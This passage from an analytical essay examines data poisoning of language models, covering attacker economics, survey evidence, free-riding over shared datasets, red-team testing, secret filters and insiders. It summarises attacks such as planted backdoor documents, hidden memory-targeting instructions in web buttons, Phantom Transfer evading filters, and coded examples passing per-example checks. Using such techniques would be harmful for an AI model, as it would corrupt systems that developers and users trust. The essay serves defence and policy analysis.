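Hospitals and other public bodies often train on records they collect themselves, so strangers on the web have little opportunity to add to them. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, an earlier survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), one participant considered poisoning unlikely because the data came from the organisation's own clinical studies. But employees and contractors could still poison such data, and the participant's reasoning doesn't apply when a public body buys a general-purpose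 model. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, even the Pentagon uses commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, so its protection depends partly on data checks at private companies.

### What different attackers can sustain

An individual can pay for a web page, a few domains or a fine-tuning run, and a group can share the work. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a Reddit group that spread invented news until DuckDuckGo's AI search feature reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The OECD's AI-written summary does not make clear whether the falsehood came through training data or live input. Live input is more likely, as it was for the journalist's page.

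Companies that want favourable mentions can treat the expense as marketing. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 attempts by 31 companies to influence AI assistants. The companies hid instructions in buttons that offer to summarise a page. These instructions told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, so they targeted its memory rather than its training data. Companies that can already get recommendations this way have little reason to pay for poisoning training data in the hope that it works next year.

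There may also be a market for data poisoning. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) mentions a "covert industry chain" that puts false data and backdoors into large models. This source is another AI-written summary of press coverage, and it gives no figures for the trade's size or success.

States can keep paying for years without a visible result. Somebody is willing to fund the Pravda network's millions of articles, whatever their purpose. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for an Israeli security institute, adds that a state could plant a backdoor long before it needed one and leave it inactive until a crisis. A commercial attacker would find it hard to justify waiting that long.

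Insiders need almost no money, because they already have access to the data. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, one participant reported that a partner company's employees, who felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Filters designed for strangers' web pages would not help much against insiders. But insiders risk their jobs, and signed records raise that risk by showing who changed what.

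### What organisations say they do

Organisations worried about poisoning before most of them did anything about it. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, most in fields such as finance, health and security. Ten said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, more than chose any other attack. Only three said they secured their machine-learning systems, and 22 said they did not. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Some expected the companies that sold them machine-learning services to handle it.

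In the 2022 survey, organisations that had already experienced an attack, expected one, or had used machine learning for longer had more protective measures in place. The organisation's size made no significant difference. The measures included general precautions such as documentation and incident plans, so the result doesn't show that small organisations could afford to filter a web corpus.

Many organisations are less exposed than researchers assume in published attacks. In the 2023 survey, 71.6% of participants said outsiders had no access to their training data. Of these, 47.1% also used no data from public sources, though 10% got more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. In a review of 16 poisoning studies that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, 13 had altered 10–30% of the training data. About half of the survey participants took less than 10% of their data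 from public sources, so an outsider could not have altered that much of it. But up to three in ten took more than 30% from public sources, and some attacks on language models need only a few hundred documents.

Newer evidence on practice is poor. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 people, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Professionals with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. ISACA, a professional association, reports that 21% of European organisations in its survey offered no formal AI training and 26% followed no AI governance framework, but its questions were not specifically about poisoning.

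IO (2025), which sells a platform for managing information security, announced that one in four organisations had fallen victim to data poisoning. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that the figure comes from a survey of 3,001 security managers in the United States and Britain, 26% of whom said this had happened to their organisation. In the 2022 survey, only two of 139 participants described a case of poisoning.

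Companies used far more AI in 2025, which may explain part of the gap. But IO has a commercial interest in the subject, and nobody checked the managers' answers. Accidents can also look like attacks. One participant in the 2022 survey recalled a new malware detection model that was worse than the previous one because a badly configured filter had given it too many examples of one malware family. If the 26% were accurate, about 780 of the surveyed organisations would have been poisoned, and it would be odd for so few to have published any details.

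### How many poisonings anyone has confirmed

Hershkovitz lists four prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning, which show how short the record of attacks is. In one, users changed the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. In another, researchers showed that Wikipedia and LAION could be poisoned, but did not corrupt the public versions. The third is the Pravda network, whose effect on trained models remains unproven. The last is a 2018 study on predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

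Only Tay is a clear example of outsiders corrupting a deployed system through what it learned. Attackers did try to mislead Gmail's classifier, but Google did not report that they had succeeded. The report of sabotaged labels comes from an anonymous survey reply that nobody can verify.

The security industry's casework adds little evidence about poisoning. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on observations from more than 625,000 customer organisations. Its eight main findings include stolen credentials and attacks on AI developers' software, but not poisoned training data, which Sophos does list as a threat. This is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because Sophos mainly monitors computers and networks, and a poisoned document that a crawler collects in the normal way would not look like a break-in.

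The lack of reports is stronger evidence against attacks that cause obvious damage than against hidden backdoors. Suppose 20 deployed models had backdoors, and each backdoor had a 5% chance of being found and made public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 36%. If the poison instead caused obvious damage, and each case had a 50% chance of being found and made public, the chance of hearing about none of the 20 would be about one in a million. So poisoning is unlikely to cause serious, visible failures often, but a fair number of hidden backdoors could exist without any reports.

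Victims may not know they were attacked, and those who do have reasons to keep it private. ISACA found that a third of European organisations couldn't say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit them, and a hidden preference in a model is harder to notice than most such attacks. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues called for machine learning flaws to be tracked in a similar way to conventional software flaws, which get an identification number in a public database. The OECD now monitors AI incidents, but largely through news coverage, where embarrassing chatbot answers are more likely to appear than hidden faults.

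### Who pays to clean a shared dataset

A company has a financial reason to adopt a defence only if it costs less than the losses it is likely to prevent, as Grosse and colleagues note. This causes trouble when many developers use the same public dataset. Let $c$ be the cost of cleaning it and $b_i$ the loss that developer $i$ could expect to avoid. Cleaning is worthwhile for the whole group, but not for any one developer, when

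$$\max_i b_i \;<\; c \;<\; \sum_i b_i$$

Suppose cleaning a public dataset costs $1.05 million and would save each of 100 developers $50,000. Together they would save $5 million, and an equal share of the bill would be $10,500, but a developer that paid the whole bill would lose $1 million. Because each developer can use the cleaned dataset without paying, each has a reason to wait for the others to pay, which economists call free-riding.

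A very large developer might save enough from cleaning a dataset to justify paying the full cost itself. It would have a reason to keep the cleaned copy private, especially if its competitors were using the original. It might also reasonably worry that publishing its filter would help attackers, but keeping the filter secret leaves smaller developers with weaker defences.

Everyone in the chain can also expect somebody else to act. The organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed relied on their suppliers, and model developers may in turn rely on dataset maintainers, who have little control over the websites they copy. Contracts can move some of the cost to a commercial supplier, but they don't work well with a volunteer project that gives its data away.

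Some defences avoid the problem because they benefit the people who pay for them. Graf and colleagues point out that website owners already want to keep out unwanted comments, and a few platforms such as WordPress host a large share of the pages with comment sections. If those platforms limited automated posting by default, they would protect their own users and reduce the amount of poison reaching every crawler. Nobody would have to agree on how to share the cost, although the platforms would have to keep updating their protections as automated posting improved.

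## Whether large research teams have the advantage

Frontier developers can pay for every defence described so far, but the claim that large research teams have the advantage also depends on their ability to test defences. Defences keep failing against adaptive attacks, so a developer can rely on one only after skilled people have repeatedly tried to break it. This takes experienced researchers and a lot of computation. Both are scarce, so by this argument the largest developers should pull ahead of attackers and smaller defenders.

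Forethought describes how such testing could work. One team sets up the best filters and audits it knows, then stops changing them while a second team tries to plant hidden behaviour that gets past them. If the attackers fail, they get more help, such as permission to insert large amounts of poison at any point in training, repeated attempts against the same defences, or access to the half-trained model's internals. Once an attack succeeds, the attackers stop changing it and the defenders try to find a reliable defence against it. If they can't, they get an extra measure, such as a record of where the data came from. Then the attackers start again.

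### What a large budget buys

One attack experiment is cheap, but a controlled study needs many. Hu and colleagues used 39 pretraining runs to compare three model sizes, two triggers and two styles of poison, with three runs for each combination and one clean model of each size. Their reported training times add up to about 37,000 chip-hours, or $110,000 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. By a similar estimate, the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained would have cost about $540,000, nearly three-quarters of it for the nine largest.

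The models in both studies were far smaller than frontier models. Hu and colleagues lacked the computing power to run their tests with less poison more than once at each rate, and they say that confirming their results at production scale would take a larger budget than theirs. A frontier developer could test larger models, but at the earlier estimate of $19 million for training a 100-billion-parameter model, 72 runs would cost nearly $1.4 billion, so even the richest developers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

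Large developers also benefit most from being able to act last, because they can afford to screen old data again and retrain when a new attack appears. And they can spread the fixed cost of a research programme over a much larger business. As an illustration, suppose a programme costs $2 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious poisoning by one percentage point. If such a poisoning would cost the developer $V$, the programme pays for itself when

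$$0.01\,V>\$2\text{ million},\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad V>\$200\text{ million}$$

| Loss from a serious poisoning | Average saving per year | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| $200 million | $2 million | 0 |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $98 million |

This shows that a large developer has more reason to pay, but it assumes that the programme works equally well for everyone. A small developer that trains only on its own records might start with a risk of 0.2% a year. No programme could lower that risk by a whole percentage point, and eliminating it would save only $100,000 a year.

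Small developers could also share the cost, if they can avoid free-riding. If ten of them, each with $50 million at stake, used similar data and ran one programme together, each would pay $200,000 and save $500,000.

### Who carried out the strongest attacks

The teams behind four of the most important recent studies were small, but large companies were involved in most of them.

| Study | Authors | Affiliations | Main experiments |
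|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | 5 | University of Washington, Allen Institute for AI | Pretraining models of up to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Draganov and colleagues | 4 | Arcadia Impact, LASR Labs, Google DeepMind | Fine-tuning existing models |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 | Anthropic, and fellows in its research programme | Pretraining and post-training models of up to 4 billion parameters |
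| Souly and colleagues | 13 | UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Alan Turing Institute, Oxford, ETH Zurich | Pretraining models of up to 13 billion parameters |

Phantom Transfer, which survived all 11 data-level defences, came from a research programme run by LASR Labs. Three of its four authors contributed equally, and only the fourth worked for a large AI company. The attack needed no pretraining, but computing costs still limited the team's testing for statistical significance.

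The 250-document study didn't depend on a large company for its main hypothesis, but it apparently did for the most expensive test of it. Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford ran the experiments that led to the hypothesis. A researcher at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, advised by two Anthropic colleagues, then trained the 72 models that tested it. The smaller experiments on continued pretraining ran on publicly funded British supercomputers.

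The author lists also support the claim that experienced researchers are scarce. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both of the studies that had Anthropic authors. Carlini had also led the study of web-scale datasets, and Rando had helped show that Glaze could not reliably protect artists. Both now work at Anthropic.

These studies show that a few people can break a defence. Breaking a defence is easier than building one that lasts, so the studies are weaker evidence that a small team could protect a large training corpus.

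### What happens when both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask whether attackers or defenders benefit when both increase their spending. Their example is a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good because the enemy can go around it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful.

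They applied the same idea to software flaws. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. Effort $A$ by the attacker finds $A$ flaws on average, effort $D$ by the defender finds $D$, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. As long as neither effort exceeds $N$, the attacker can expect to find this many flaws that the defender has missed:

$$S=A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

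With ten flaws and an effort of 1 on each side, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If both sides increase their effort to 5, the number rises to 2.5. It falls to 0.9 when both reach 9, and to zero at 10. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

The formula also gives the effort an attacker needs to expect one usable flaw, which is $N/(N-D)$. With ten flaws, raising the defender's effort from 1 to 5 raises the attacker's from 1.1 to 2, but raising it from 5 to 9 raises the attacker's from 2 to 10. If poisoning works in a similar way, a developer that can afford to close only half the openings gets poor value, which is a good argument for large teams.

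The comparison works well for vulnerabilities such as lapsed domains, which a developer can fix by checking hashes. It works less well for disguised poison such as Phantom Transfer, because knowing about an attack isn't always enough to stop it.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but developers keep collecting data from new sources. If the number of flaws doubles along with both sides' efforts, the number the attacker can use doubles too. With 20 flaws and an effort of 10 on each side, the attacker can expect to have 5 usable flaws instead of 2.5. A large team therefore gains on attackers only if it fixes flaws faster than its data collection adds them.

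### Whether secret filters are safer

An attacker who doesn't have a developer's filter or model has to test the poison on something else, and the results may not carry over. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned three further models on the same poisoned datasets. The data favouring Reagan succeeded 96% of the time in Qwen3-14B, 74% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only 6% in Gemma-4-12B. The data favouring Catholicism succeeded 12% of the time in Qwen, 40% in Llama and 38% in Gemma. An attacker who chose between the two datasets by testing them on Qwen or Llama would have picked the wrong one for Gemma.

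Computer security has a long-standing argument against relying on secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A stolen key is much easier to replace than a whole system. A developer that relies on keeping its filter's design secret has a similar problem, because one leak could force it to design another filter and screen all its old data again.

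Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding a filter's faults. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the evidence inconclusive on whether publishing software's source code helps attackers or defenders more, and there is even less evidence about poison filters. Rewriting planted comments to suit published filters did not significantly help them get through, which is mildly reassuring for open developers. But that was only one kind of poison, and Graf and colleagues say researchers still need to study how far attackers could exploit such information.

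The best policy is probably to test a filter against people who know exactly how it works, then keep the details private. Forethought's proposals do both, letting attackers try repeatedly to beat the defences during testing and having the company limit who knows how they work. Secrecy then adds some extra protection, but it does harm if a developer uses it as a reason to skip the testing.

Researchers face a similar choice about publishing attacks. Souly and colleagues released their findings but no code or data that might help attackers. They argued that publicity helps defenders more, because an attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. The code for the other three studies is public, which lets small developers test their defences but also saves attackers some work.

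### Research done by AI systems

Large staffs may matter less as AI systems take over parts of the research. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 plan 10,000 topics and write poisoned documents about them in up to 50 styles. The 500,000 documents averaged about 200 tokens. One person writing them at five minutes each would have needed more than 20 years of full-time work. The model's output would cost about $1,500 at an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens.

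Half the team worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so this is partly a developer's account of its own product. The team also didn't measure how much research time the model saved. Writing thousands of similar documents is easy to automate, and a model that can do it may still be unable to invent a new attack or notice a badly designed experiment.

Defenders can automate work too, by using language models to judge data and question finished models. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-term effect of automated searches for software flaws was unclear. Better tools could help attackers first, as in their model, but if both sides used similar tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. A developer might similarly ask several widely available models to design poison, assuming that attackers will do the same.

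Repeating the experiments by Hu and colleagues would take about 37,000 chip-hours of pretraining, even if AI systems ran them with little human supervision. Automating research could therefore reduce the advantage of a large staff while increasing the advantage of a large computing budget.

### Models trained on the public web

Large developers probably have an advantage over smaller ones that also train on web text, but it is much less clear that they are gaining on attackers. A developer that doubles the number of pages it collects roughly doubles the chance that a particular planted page is among them. Souly and colleagues point out that if the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same, the attacker's task therefore gets easier as datasets grow. Larger models may also retain more of the effects of poisoning, although the evidence on this conflicts.

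A small developer can often avoid the problem of poisoned web data. A company that wants a model to sort its invoices, for example, can train it on its own records and gains little from billions of web pages. But a small team building a general-purpose model needs the same web text as everyone else and has less money to check it.

Government institutes can reduce this gap by paying for research that small developers cannot afford, as the UK AI Security Institute did with the 250-document study and IARPA did with TrojAI. The findings are public, but somebody still has to apply them to each dataset. Shared clean datasets reduce the gap more because one team checks the data for every user, although any poison the team misses reaches all of them.

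### Organisations that fine-tune

An organisation's size matters less when it fine-tunes a model on data it chooses itself, because it can check a small dataset cheaply with published detectors. But some poison gets past every available filter, and larger models may offer no protection. Draganov and colleagues made datasets favouring 30 public figures and trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on them. The preference took hold for more figures in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 4- or 12-billion-parameter models.

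Hosted fine-tuning, where customers send their data to the company that owns the model, could give small organisations the benefit of a large company's screening, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's service to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with examples that included harmful answers. Draganov and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their poisoned data, so any screening OpenAI applied did not prevent the attack. OpenAI may have improved its checks since then.

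Checking each example separately can also miss poison. Davies and colleagues showed in 2025 that ordinary variations in a model's answers can carry a hidden code, even when every answer looks harmless. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks and, for each, mixed 1,035 coded examples with 1,035 ordinary ones. A judge given the code removed all the coded examples and kept all the ordinary ones, but a real company wouldn't have the code. Its advantage might instead be that it could notice similar poison in data from several customers.

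An organisation can also limit the damage without finding the poison. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent can do, such as by running it in an isolated environment, allowing only approved commands, or asking a person to confirm risky ones. A hospital with no machine-learning researchers could do this, and these limits would work against a malicious command regardless of how the backdoor got into the model. They would not help much against biased advice or subtly insecure code.

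### Insiders

Large teams may be more vulnerable to insiders, because more people can tamper with the data. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with permission to change the training data has a one in 10,000 chance of sabotaging it in a given year. The chance that at least one person does so is 0.2% with 20 such people and 18% with 2,000. A large company can reduce the risk by giving few people that permission and requiring a second person to approve each change. In a very small team, one person may collect, filter and train on the data with nobody to check the work.

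Secret filters are also less useful against insiders, since some insiders know how the filters work. The main remedy is a tamper-proof record of the training data, which large developers can more easily afford. But Forethought thinks companies will probably have to rely on audits without such a record if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. It would therefore put about 55% of additional research effort into defences for that situation, and 40% into defences for companies that have a tamper-proof record.
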